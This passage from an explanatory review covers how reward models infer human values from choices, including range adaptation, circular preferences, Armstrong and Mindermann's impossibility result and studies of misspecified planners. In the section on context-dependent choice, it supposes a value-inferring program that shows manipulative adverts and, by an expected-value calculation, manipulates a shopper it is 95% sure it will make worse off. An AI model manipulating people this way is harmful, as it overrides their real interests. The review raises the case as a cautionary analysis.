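The symbols from the 2018 experiment show how large the error can be when value is relative. The better €1 symbol pays 75 cents on average and the worse one 25 cents. The better 10-cent symbol pays 7.5 cents and the worse one 2.5. Imagine a participant who cares only about money but has fully adapted to the range of each pair, and who picks the better symbol 80% of the time in both. (The choice rates in this example are illustrative.)

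Suppose a program is given the payoffs of the €1 symbols and uses her choices between them to estimate how reliably she chooses. She picks the better symbol 80% of the time, which is odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The true difference between the symbols is €0.50, so β is 1.386 / 0.50, or 2.77 per euro.

The program then receives her choices between the 10-cent symbols. She again picks the better one 80% of the time, so the program infers that it is worth €0.50 more to her than the other, when the true difference is €0.05. Someone who followed the Boltzmann model with the same β would have picked the better symbol only 53% of the time.

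Next she compares symbols from different pairs. She now has to recall what she learned in two contexts, so suppose she is less reliable and picks the better 10-cent symbol over the worse €1 symbol 65% of the time. The logarithm of the odds, 65 to 35, is 0.619. Dividing this by β gives the 10-cent symbol an advantage of €0.22, although it actually pays €0.175 less.

| Comparison | True difference (€) | How often she picks the first symbol | Inferred difference (€) | How often a Boltzmann chooser would pick it |
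|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better €1 symbol against worse €1 symbol | 0.50 | 80% | 0.50 | 80% |
| Better 10-cent symbol against worse 10-cent symbol | 0.05 | 80% | 0.50 | 53% |
| Better 10-cent symbol against worse €1 symbol | −0.175 | 65% | 0.22 | 38% |

An assistant that relied on these estimates would waste her money. It would pay 40 cents to swap the worse 10-cent symbol for the better one, though the swap earns her only 5 cents. Given a free choice between the better 10-cent symbol and the worse €1 symbol, it would take the 10-cent one and lose her 17.5 cents on average.

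A different β would not solve the problem. If the program had estimated her reliability from the 10-cent pair, β would have been 27.7 per euro, and the program would have estimated the difference between the €1 symbols as 5 cents instead of 50. Giving each pair its own β corrects both of those errors, but not the reversal between pairs. She picks the better 10-cent symbol more than half the time, so with any positive β the program would infer that this symbol has the higher value.

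Checking how well the model fits would not expose the problem either. With the worse €1 symbol set at zero, scores of 0.50 for the better €1 symbol, 0.22 for the better 10-cent symbol and −0.28 for the worse 10-cent symbol reproduce all three of her choice rates exactly. More observations would only make these estimates more precise. She learned relative values and now applies them consistently, so her choices look just like those of someone who really values the symbols that way.

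With decoys, by contrast, a program could at least detect that the Boltzmann model is wrong. If a shopper's odds of choosing one phone over another change when a third appears, no fixed set of scores fits his choices in both situations.

### When nobody compares across pairs

The data a program learns from often include no choices between symbols from different pairs. Choices within a pair reveal only the difference between its two scores. Adding ten to the scores of both 10-cent symbols, for example, would not change the predicted probability of any choice in the data. The offset between the pairs therefore remains unknown, however many choices the person makes within them.

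The program still needs some number for it. Statisticians commonly penalise large scores, which shrinks estimates towards zero unless the data support larger values. With plenty of data, this barely affects the difference within each pair, but it centres each pair's scores on zero. For the participant in the example, the better symbol in each pair gets about +0.25 and the worse one −0.25. The program then predicts that she will choose the better 10-cent symbol over the worse €1 symbol 80% of the time. It predicts this error, which a fully range-adapted person makes, without having observed any choices between pairs.

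The program would make much the same mistake about someone who valued the symbols correctly. Suppose a second participant follows the Boltzmann model and picks the better 10-cent symbol only 53% of the time. The program correctly infers a difference of 5 cents and gives the two symbols +0.025 and −0.025. But it still gives the worse €1 symbol −0.25, so it ranks the better 10-cent symbol above the worse €1 symbol, even though this participant would usually choose the €1 symbol if offered both.

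Rawat works through a similar case in which a machine's owner can keep or replace its engine. The true reward for keeping the engine is 1.0 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage, and the reward for replacing it is always −0.5. Rawat applies direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy straight from comparisons and leaves the scores implicit in that policy. The difference between the recovered scores for keeping and replacing is exactly right at each mileage. But the recovered score for keeping the engine is 0.24 at low mileage and 0.30 at high mileage, which reverses the true order.

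The offset matters when someone uses the scores to compare things across contexts, such as deciding which of two engines to buy or which of a person's goals to spend money on. An owner deciding whether to keep or replace her current engine can ignore it, and so can a chatbot developer who uses a reward model only to compare answers to the same prompt.

Asking people to compare symbols across contexts removes the arbitrary offset, and a single comparison, repeated often enough, links two pairs. For the participant who values the symbols correctly, it shows that the better 10-cent symbol is worth €0.175 less than the worse €1 symbol. For the range-adapted participant, it gives the 10-cent symbol the €0.22 advantage in the table. More comparisons across contexts therefore help only if the person's choices between contexts reflect what she values, which transfer tests cast doubt on.

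### What a third option can reveal

Another way to collect richer data is to let people choose from three or more options at once. This can make the results worse if the program still assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Xu and colleagues describe a population in which 60% of people prefer one type of message and 40% prefer another. When people choose between one message of each type, a reward model correctly gives the popular type a higher score. If people instead choose among two messages of the popular type and one of the other, the 60% split evenly between the two popular messages, so the three messages get 30%, 30% and 40% of the choices. The reward model then gives the less popular type the higher score, by ln(4/3), or about 0.29.

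They found the same reversal when they trained a reward model on answers from the chatbot models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 stood in for the human judges, with instructions that led it to choose GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time. When each training example contained one answer from each model, the reward model predicted the preferred answer correctly in about 70% of tests. When each example contained one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, its accuracy fell below 50%. The main experiment used only one prompt and no human judges, but the result is what we would expect, because three similar answers that share 70% of the choices get about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%.

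Xu and colleagues say this flaw is not pronounced in the usual method, where people compare only two answers at a time. But a third option can still affect what a model learns if it appears in other comparisons in the same dataset. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) trained a policy on simulated people's pairwise preferences among red, blue and green options. When the data included only red and blue, the policy almost always chose blue, which most of the simulated people preferred to red. When the data also included comparisons with green, the policy almost always chose red.

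*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites an earlier result that helps explain this. When people disagree, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that rewards an option for every rival it beats. Suppose 55% of people prefer blue to red, 55% prefer blue to green, and 95% prefer red to green. Blue wins a majority against each rival, but red wins 70% of its comparisons on average and blue only 55%, so red gets the higher score. Without green, blue would be ahead. The model assumes that an option's score does not depend on the other options, but here the estimated score depends on which rivals the developer put in the data.

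A more flexible model can make better use of choices among three options. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) uses *random-utility models*, in which each person has a value for every option and chooses the available one with the highest value. The values vary from person to person, and the program tries to learn their distribution. The Boltzmann model is the special case in which the values vary independently and follow a particular bell-like curve. The paper instead lets the values be correlated, so that someone who likes "cat" more than most people do will tend to like "feline" more too.

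They prove that choices between pairs can't reveal these correlations. In the pet example, people might be split evenly between any two of the three words. That would be true if the values were unrelated, and equally true if "cat" and "feline" almost always had nearly the same value. Choices among all three words distinguish the cases. Unrelated values give each word a third of the choices, while nearly identical values for "cat" and "feline" give "dog" a half and the others a quarter each. More generally, in a model where the values follow a joint bell curve, infinitely many patterns of correlation predict the same pairwise choices, but only one predicts a given set of choices from every group of three. (This ignores changes that could never affect a choice, such as adding the same amount to all of a person's values.)

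Even with correlated values, a random-utility model cannot produce the attraction effect when the decoy increases the favoured option's own share of choices. Suppose half of shoppers choose a $300 phone over a $200 phone, and that when the shop adds a decoy, 60% choose the $300 phone, 38% the $200 phone and 2% the decoy. In the model, anyone who chooses the $300 phone from the three must value it at least as highly as the $200 phone, so they would also have been willing to choose it from the two. Ties aside, adding an option therefore cannot raise the $300 phone's share above 50%. For its share to rise by 10 percentage points, some people's values must have changed when the decoy appeared, but the model assumes that values don't depend on what is on offer. It can explain a milder effect in which the decoy takes more customers from the $200 phone than from the $300 phone, but neither phone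 gains.

### Disagreement between people

In the examples with messages and pets, every individual could be globally consistent, and the odds shift only because the data combine people with different tastes. The same is true of the main recent result on when a single score can represent preferences.

Dong and colleagues consider three answers where people prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each two-thirds of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each preference requires a score difference of ln 2, or about 0.69. The differences must add up to zero because the cycle ends at the answer where it began, but these add up to 2.08, so no set of scores can fit the preferences. The best-fitting reward model gives all three answers the same score, which predicts a 50% preference in every comparison.

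One paper proves that a reward model's avoidable error has exactly two parts. The first comes from failing to distinguish between answers that people tell apart, and the second from circular preferences that no single score can represent. Representing the answers in more detail reduces the first part but, under a mild assumption, raises the minimum size of the second, because it reveals circular preferences that a less detailed representation would hide. In the paper's experiments with artificial data and real preference data, including people's rankings of sushi, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

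This theorem concerns pooled judgements. Dong and colleagues assume that each annotator has fixed values and makes random mistakes, so circular preferences in their model come from disagreement between annotators. If one person's preferences were circular because each comparison changed how they saw the answers, no single score could represent those preferences either. But checking for circular preferences would not detect the range-adapted participant, because her preferences between the symbols form a consistent ranking.

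If adding a third option changes the odds between two others, a developer can't tell from data pooled across people whether people have different tastes or each person's values shift with the context. If the third option raises the share of people who choose one of the original two, as in the strong attraction effect, that would point to shifting values, provided the people who were offered it were otherwise like those who weren't. In less extreme cases, the developer would need to watch the same person choose repeatedly, with and without the third option.

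## Can values be inferred when it is unknown how a person departs from optimality?

Suppose the developer does watch one person choose repeatedly, with and without the third option, until a program can predict what she will choose in any context. The program still has to separate the choices that express her values from those that are mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann show why no amount of data would let it do this, even if it favoured simple explanations over complicated ones.

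### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the program already knows the person's policy and how her environment works. The program must then split the policy into a reward function and a planner. The only test of a split is whether the planner, given that reward function, would produce the observed policy.

Every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function. For example, the shopper who drives across town for the phone but not for the camera might care only about protecting seabirds, but plan so badly that he shops this way instead. This explanation is absurd, but his purchases can't rule it out.

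When it is unknown how a person departs from optimality, their behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. A program that acts on their behalf therefore has no useful guarantee of serving them well. Its *regret* is the value it loses compared with the best thing it could have done. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever the program does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible. That reward function could be the person's.

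A milder ambiguity remains even when the program knows the planner. In a task with several steps, for example, one could add a bonus for entering a situation and a penalty for leaving it that cancels the bonus, without changing the behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a proof that, for a standard noisily optimal planner, only changes of this kind leave the behaviour the same. But *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that two reward functions that fit the same behaviour may predict different behaviour in a new environment. Watching the person in several environments reduces this ambiguity, but it doesn't help when the planner is unknown, because a planner that ignores values can reproduce her behaviour in all of them.

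### Why simplicity doesn't help

We would normally reject the seabird theory because it is needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann make this idea precise by measuring an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes its planner and reward function. They then construct three explanations that are very short but useless:

- **A perfect maximiser.** The reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The shopper wants to drive for the phone and to buy the camera nearby, and never makes a mistake.
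- **A perfect minimiser.** The reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward. The shopper hates everything he does and does it without fail.
- **An indifferent agent.** The reward is always 0, and the planner produces the observed policy whatever the reward. The shopper wants nothing.

The three useless explanations are among the simplest that fit the policy. For any planner and reward function that fit, applying the planner to the reward function takes one short instruction and produces the policy. So no explanation that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Each of the three needs only that description and a few more lines of code, so all three are close to the minimum length.

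The true explanation of a person's behaviour is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, affects how much they will pay for something. A full account of a person would have to include the strength of this bias and the reason it seems to affect chocolate more than wine. It would also have to define what counts as a bias, and cultures differ on this and individuals change their minds about it. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of the argument is a conjecture.

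But a preference for simpler explanations would fail even if the conjecture were false. If every reward in the true explanation is reversed, and the planner reverses them back before using them, the new explanation predicts exactly the same behaviour and is hardly any longer. So simplicity barely favours a person's real values over their exact opposite.

One objection is that a program's length depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which the true explanation takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and assume a language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short to write. That seems fair, since nobody could design a language to favour the right answer without already knowing it. They also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the indifferent agent, which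 runs about as fast as the policy. Counting only the planner's complexity, or only the reward function's, doesn't help either, because the maximiser has a very simple planner and the indifferent agent has a very simple reward function.

As with the maximiser, a reward can be constructed to fit any behaviour when people are assumed to choose with some randomness. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that one can always set the reward for an action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. If she picks one symbol 80% of the time and another 20%, the rewards are −0.22 and −1.61, and a Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 would pick the symbols at exactly those rates. The fit is perfect because the reward only restates the behaviour.

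### Three readings of a context-dependent choice

The range-adapted participant in the euro example picked the better symbol equally often in each pair, then preferred a 10-cent symbol to a €1 symbol that paid more on average. We can split her policy in at least three ways that aren't absurd.

| Reading | What she values | Why she picks the 10-cent symbol | Which symbol a helper should pick for her |
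|---|---|---|---|
| Rational planner, reward that changes with context | Money, and symbols that were the best on offer | She likes it more | The 10-cent symbol |
| Range-adapting planner, fixed reward | Money | She remembers its value on the wrong scale | The €1 symbol |
| Repeating planner, fixed reward | Money | She has picked it more often | The €1 symbol |

An experimenter can distinguish range adaptation from repetition by varying the range of payoffs independently of how often the person has chosen each symbol, then observing the person's further choices. This works because each explanation specifies a planner with definite predictions. A planner that could combine range and repetition in any way would fit every result.

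Observing more behaviour cannot distinguish range adaptation from the first reading in its most general form, in which rewards can depend on context. Suppose experiments show that she values every symbol by its position in its range. We could then write a reward function that gives each symbol that range-adapted value in each context, and say that she pursues it rationally. The two accounts would predict the same choices in every possible context. A tendency to repeat choices can likewise be described as a preference for what is familiar.

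Narrower versions of the first reading, such as Molinaro and Collins's idea of an internal reward for getting the best outcome, make testable predictions. Experiments can therefore identify which features of a context change her choices, but not whether those features change what is good for her or only distort how she pursues it. To decide between these, we need a further assumption, such as that a cent is worth the same to her whichever symbol she earns it from. With this assumption, we can reject the first reading and use experiments to work out her planner.

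*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a limit on how well a helper can do without such an assumption. Suppose her choices would be the same whether she truly prefers the 10-cent symbol or is mistaken about it. A helper that sees only those choices must recommend each symbol with the same probability in both cases. The probabilities of recommending the two symbols add up to at most one, so in one of the cases the helper is right at most half the time. More data of the same kind can't change this. According to the paper, a reliable statement of her preferences, an intervention, or a justified restriction on the possibilities could distinguish the cases. But an intervention helps only if she would respond differently in the two cases, which the general form of the first reading rules out.

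The choice between readings matters even more when a program can control the context. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a system that can show people manipulative adverts and might then conclude that they really want what they buy. Suppose that the shopper would get 10 units of value if left alone. An advert could give him a craving for a cheap gadget. If the craving counts as something he values, satisfying it is worth 100 units, and if it doesn't, he ends up with only 6. A program that gives the first reading a probability of just 5% expects 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 6, or 10.7 units, from showing the advert. It would therefore manipulate him, even though it was 95% sure that this would make him worse off. (The numbers are illustrative.)

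### How much does a wrong planner cost?

A program that only has to imitate someone doesn't need to know her values, so it can ignore this problem. Inferring her values requires assuming a planner, usually the Boltzmann model, which will never be exactly right. It would be reassuring if small errors in the planner led to only small errors in the inferred values.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a model can predict a person's behaviour almost exactly and still lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Their theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any assumed model of how people choose actions and any set of recorded actions, they construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts and for whom the recorded actions are the most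 likely ones, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

The example assumes that this person is strongly drawn to exactly the recorded actions, but only if her values are very different from those the program would infer. If each attraction covers a narrow enough range of actions, it hardly changes her overall behaviour. But the data consist entirely of actions within those ranges, so they strongly support the wrong conclusion. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, which is reasonable because nobody's biases are designed around a particular dataset.

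They also prove a more hopeful result. If people's choices respond smoothly enough to what they value, then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*c*) × average error in the planner,

where the planner's error measures how much its predicted choice probabilities differ from the real ones. The number *c* measures how sharply the logarithm of a choice's probability curves as the person's values change. The bound requires *c* to be above zero for both the real person and the assumed planner, a condition called strong log-concavity. When it holds, halving the planner's error halves the bound.

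A fully range-adapted person does not meet this condition. Her probability of picking the better of two symbols stays at 80% whether it is better by 5 cents or by 50, so *c* is zero and the bound gives no information.

In simulations, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the assumed planner led to small errors in the inferred reward. Their simulated people had biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence about controlling their movements. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and trained a program to imitate them. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the assumed planner moved from near-perfect play towards the imitated human play, the inferred reward steadily improved. This is encouraging, but the only unknown part of the reward was the position of the landing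 pad, which is far easier to describe than a person's values. The researchers also already had a model of human play to move the planner towards.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to this way of measuring errors in the reward. Multiplying every reward by a thousand produces a huge numerical error but changes no decision, while rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are numerically close but lead to opposite actions. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is usually false, and don't show how often strong log-concavity holds.

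An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023), identifies exactly which mistakes about the planner are harmless when the program has unlimited data. If the program only has to find the best policy, the Boltzmann model works for anyone who, in every situation, takes the best action more often than any other and takes every action at least occasionally. If the program must also rank all the imperfect policies correctly, the Boltzmann model can be wrong only about β. With a model that assumes people always choose optimally, no mistake about the planner is harmless.

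This result explains why the Boltzmann model works for some purposes with the range-adapted participant and fails for others. A program that uses the model can learn which symbol to pick for her in each original pair. But if it has time to help with only one pair, it can't determine that the €1 pair matters more, and it doesn't learn which symbol is best when the choice is between symbols from different pairs.

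Skalse and Abate also found that none of the standard models is robust to a mistake about how much the person discounts the future, or about how her actions affect the world. In that analysis, the inferred reward had to give exactly the right best policy or ranking of policies, which left open whether a nearly correct model would give nearly correct answers. Their 2024 work measures how much two reward functions differ in the policies they favour. They conclude that even very mild mistakes about the planner can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

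This is compatible with the experiments of Hong and colleagues. Skalse and Abate study what a program can guarantee across a wide class of reward functions, while Hong and colleagues tested particular biases with only one unknown number. A program that starts with a lot of information about what someone might want has fewer ways to go wrong. Skalse and Abate note that some of their negative results may not hold if one restricts the possible reward functions.

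### When mistakes are informative

A departure from optimality can also help a program that knows about it. Someone who makes more mistakes when two options are close in value reveals roughly how much she prefers one to the other, whereas someone who always takes the better option reveals only which one she prefers. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) proves that in some tasks perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing about which of many reward functions a person has, while a Boltzmann chooser's choice probabilities identify it exactly.

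*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* has a related result about people who improve with practice. If a program assumes only that a person's average loss compared with the best policy shrinks towards zero, it can infer her preferred action in each situation but nothing general about how she ranks the other actions. To infer more, it needs a stronger assumption, such as the Boltzmann model.

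Chan and colleagues also simulated drivers merging into traffic. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars however much they cared about speed. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead did the same unless they cared a lot about speed, in which case they left the road to overtake. A program that was given each driver's planning horizon could extract about half of the information needed to identify which of four reward functions a short-sighted driver had, but almost none of it from a far-sighted driver. Range adaptation, by contrast, removes information within a pair of options, because it hides how much better one is than the other.

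The benefit depends on having the right kind of model. In simulations where people had systematic biases, inferring their values with the Boltzmann model could be worse than keeping the initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because she hasn't noticed a larger one further away, and the program would infer that the larger one isn't worth much to her. Chan and colleagues found that inference was often much better when the program used the right type of bias, even if the estimate of its strength was wrong. They tested this only on simulated people, whose values they knew.

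### Can a program learn the biases from data?

Researchers don't have to specify the biases in advance if a program can learn them. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this using a neural network as the planner, which predicted how a person would move given a map and a reward function. They could also work backwards from observed movements, adjusting the reward function until the network predicted them.

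The impossibility result means that this can't work without assumptions, so they made two. The first was that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. For the second, they tried two alternatives, each with its own algorithm:

- **Some rewards are known.** The first algorithm trains the planner on tasks where the program knows what the person wants. It then holds the planner fixed and infers the reward in new tasks.
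- **People are close to optimal.** The second algorithm trains the planner to imitate simulated perfect choosers. It then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the observed behaviour.

They tested both on 12 kinds of simulated people moving around grids with rewards on some squares. Six followed a fixed strategy, one optimal and the others biased, for instance towards nearby rewards. The other six were noisy versions of these. The program inferred a reward function and used it to plan a route, which they scored by the true rewards.

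The first algorithm earned 89.5% of the maximum possible reward on average and the second about 86%. Training the same network to assume the Boltzmann model earned 79.7%, and training it to assume perfect choice earned 67.0%. Learning the biases was therefore better than assuming the wrong ones. But the network also planned imprecisely. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact calculation that assumed near-optimal choice earned 98.1%, while the learned planners earned 86% to 89%.

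Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss of precision outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. Their results support this for the six people without noise, but not for the noisy ones, for whom the exact calculation earned 48% on average and the first algorithm about 92%. Learning the biases seems most valuable when the assumed planner is badly wrong.

One of their tests shows the impossibility result in practice. They ran the second algorithm without first training the planner on perfect choosers, which removed the assumption that people are close to optimal. Acting on the rewards it inferred then earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Yet this version predicted 72% of the optimal person's moves on new maps, compared with 64% for the version that kept the assumption. A developer who chose between the versions by how well they predicted moves would therefore have picked the one that had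 learned almost nothing about what the person wanted.

The assumption that people plan in the same way across tasks is hard to judge when choices depend on context. A person who always rescales by the range satisfies it, because her rule stays the same even though its results change. But she violates it if she rescales more as she practises, or if she relies on habit in one kind of choice and careful comparison in another. Shah and colleagues regard the assumption as strong, since people probably have different biases for different tasks.

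### Where could the missing assumption come from?

Theorists have recently tended to look for suitable assumptions rather than dispute Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Rawat concludes that reward models can produce useful policies, but that without extra environments or restrictions, behaviour and preferences only partly determine the reward.

Known rewards can supply the restriction. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts the impossibility result and proposes collecting behaviour in tasks where researchers know or can label the reward. A program would learn from these examples to infer rewards from behaviour, without modelling the planner. The experiments with symbols could provide such examples, since the researchers set the payoffs. However, treating the payoffs as the participants' reward assumes that they care only about money, which rejects the first reading in advance. To apply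 the program to choices between phones or medical treatments, researchers must also assume that people rescale the value of these options much as they rescale the value of symbols.

Another source is what people assume about each other. We routinely judge that a friend has made a mistake, and others often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to us too, so we must share assumptions that we didn't learn by observation alone, which they call *normative assumptions*. A program could adopt them, for instance by assuming that people don't systematically seek the opposite of what they want. Such assumptions rule out the perfect minimiser, but they help less with the shopper, because reasonable people could disagree about whether loving a bargain is a mistake. Asking him may not settle it either, since people's statements about their own values can change with the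 order of the questions.

Theories of efficient coding might help decide such cases. If a mind with limited precision has to rescale values, that is a reason to attribute the effect of range to the planner rather than to the person's values. Armstrong and Mindermann mention the similar idea of treating apparent biases as good uses of limited thought in the environment where humans evolved. But they think this would be extremely hard to carry out, and they reject its assumption that people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

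A program could also look at how a decision came about. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently. She calls, which means matching his bet. She may want to win money and judge by the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge by his confidence that he has the better hand. Her decision fits both goals, even though they are opposites. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code and see whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose.

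The same approach might distinguish between the interpretations of the participant's choice. If brain recordings showed that she had kept an accurate record of what each symbol paid and still chose the 10-cent one, that would count against the idea that she had lost track of the amounts. But researchers would first have to establish that a pattern of activity represents how much a symbol pays and not how much she likes it, which they usually do by comparing the activity with her choices.

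## How can context be built into the model of the person?

No program can infer someone's values without assuming something about how she chooses, but a developer can make a better assumption than the Boltzmann model. Most proposed improvements still assume that people pursue fixed values imperfectly, but they let one more thing about the person vary, such as what she believes, how reliably she chooses, how far ahead she looks or which features of the task she notices. The program then estimates that factor along with her values.

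The Boltzmann model made two errors about the range-adapted participant in the euro example. It exaggerated the difference between the two 10-cent symbols tenfold, and it ranked the better one above a €1 symbol that pays more. This participant is a good test case because a repair to the model can correct the first error without correcting the second.

### What the person believes and senses

A choice that looks bad may be the best one given a person's mistaken beliefs about the world. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019) assume that people and animals act optimally according to their own internal model of a task, even if that model is wrong. They then look for the internal model under which the observed actions would be the best ones.

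They illustrate it with a virtual-reality game about catching fireflies. A firefly flashes briefly on a plain, and the player steers to where she thinks it was, earning a reward if she stops close enough. She senses her own movement only roughly, so she has to keep estimating where she is. If she always stops short, she may be saving effort, or she may believe the controls carry her further than they do.

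The developer supplies a record of the player's movements and a description of the game with adjustable numbers, such as how strongly the controls work. Before using the record, the program trains a neural network to play well under every setting of those numbers. It then estimates what the player sensed, reconstructs her beliefs from moment to moment, and adjusts the numbers until the network's actions match hers as closely as possible.

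Daptardar and colleagues tested the method on simulated players. In a simple version, where the player could only go left, go right or stop, the true settings nearly always fell within the method's 95% margins of error. The method also worked in a version with continuous steering, where the reconstructed beliefs closely matched the player's real ones. But in these tests it recovered the player's controls and the noise in her movements, not what she wanted. The method can in principle estimate rewards too, though Daptardar and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs and rewards can't be uniquely estimated together unless the model is tightly restricted. They also note that fitting a real animal's behaviour well would not prove that the animal belongs to the assumed family of players.

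We could describe the range-adapted participant as someone who falsely believes that the better 10-cent symbol pays more than the worse €1 symbol. But a model that allows any belief about any symbol would fit any choice she made. To be useful, the model needs a rule for how her experience led to her beliefs, and range adaptation is one candidate.

An observer can also misjudge a person's goals by ignoring the noise in her senses and muscles. Human movements become more variable as the command to the muscles gets stronger, so someone who reaches gently may be trying to be accurate rather than to save effort. *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System* (Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf, 2021) builds this kind of noise into a method for inferring the cost function that a person's movements minimise. For each candidate cost function, the method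 computes the best way to move given this noise, and then how probable the recorded movements would be. It searches for the cost function that makes them most probable.

Wrong assumptions about noise can cause large errors in the goals inferred from behaviour. In simulated reaching movements with three unknown costs (for effort, final speed and final acceleration), the typical error in the inferred costs was 0.027 on a logarithmic scale when the program accounted for noise growing with signal strength. The error rose to 1.766 when the program ignored this growth, and was still 0.702 when it assumed constant noise of the right average size.

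Schultheis and colleagues also applied the method to a monkey's reaching movements. The inferred costs produced simulated movements much like the real ones, but nobody knows the monkey's true costs. In their examples, they also took as given how the arm moves and how noisy the senses and muscles are. Movement researchers often have good measurements of these things, but researchers who study value rarely have comparable ones.

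Noise of this kind could explain half of what the range-adapted participant does. Under Weber's law, sensory uncertainty grows in proportion to the size of the stimulus. If her uncertainty about money grew in the same way, telling 7.5 cents from 2.5 would be as hard as telling 75 from 25, and she would pick the better symbol equally often in both pairs. A program that assumed this could correctly infer that one 10-cent symbol is worth three times the other. But with proportional noise she would still prefer a symbol worth 25 cents to one worth 7.5, so it can't explain the reversal.

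### How reliably she chooses and how far ahead she looks

The Boltzmann model's β, which measures how reliably someone picks the better option, may depend on how she expresses her preferences. Steering a robot through a task is harder than saying which of two routes looks better, yet developers often use the same β for both. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimated β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and decisions about when to stop a robot.

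Their method starts with a calibration phase, in which a person gives feedback as if she had a particular reward function that the program knows. The program picks the β that makes her answers most probable, then uses it to interpret her feedback when the reward is unknown. In simulations with four calibration rewards and five answers for each, estimating β this way worked almost as well as knowing its true value.

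Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose someone picks an option worth one unit less to her than the best available. With β = 1, the model gives that choice a probability of at most 37% under her true values. With β = 10, it gives at most about 0.005%, so one such mistake is enough for the program to practically rule out her true values. But if she never makes mistakes, her true values remain among the best-fitting ones whatever β the program uses.

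The estimated β also helped with some systematic biases. It improved inference about simulated people who were short-sighted or who attended too much to the most intense moments, although a program that knew the exact bias often did much better. It did not help with simulated people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven real people, who found it hard to give demonstrations because the controls were slippery. Fitting β improved inference from the demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people already answered almost perfectly.

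Calibration requires people to act on a reward function they are given, which is easier with coloured squares on a grid than with anything they care about. In the euro example, even using a separate β for each pair does not correct the reversal between pairs.

How far ahead a person plans may also depend on the situation. A pedestrian might think several steps ahead on an empty pavement but only about the next step when a car is close. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, model this with several planners that share one reward function but add up rewards over different numbers of steps. The program first learns the reward function and trains the planners together, giving them equal weight. It then holds the reward function and planners fixed and learns how much weight each planner should have in each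 situation.

They tested it on recordings of 52 people crossing simulated roads and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted what people did next in the maps and traffic scenarios set aside for the test.

| Method | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, with no limit on foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Mixture of planners, fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
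| Mixture of planners, varying with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting foresight vary with the situation accounts for only three or four points of the improvement over the standard method. The rest comes from the other changes, such as limiting foresight at all.

The new planner improved the predictions without greatly changing the inferred values. The reward function inferred with it correlated with the standard method's at about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking, and in most cases repeated runs of a single method agreed only slightly better than that. The better predictions therefore don't show that the program learned more about what people wanted.

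It is also unclear whether the program measured foresight. Near other vehicles, it gave more weight to short-sighted planners in the crossing task and to far-sighted ones in the overtaking task. People with higher anxiety scores showed less variation in inferred foresight, but the association was no longer statistically significant after Kim and colleagues controlled for task performance. As a better test, they suggest putting the same people under time pressure and seeing whether their inferred foresight changes.

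### How she sees the task

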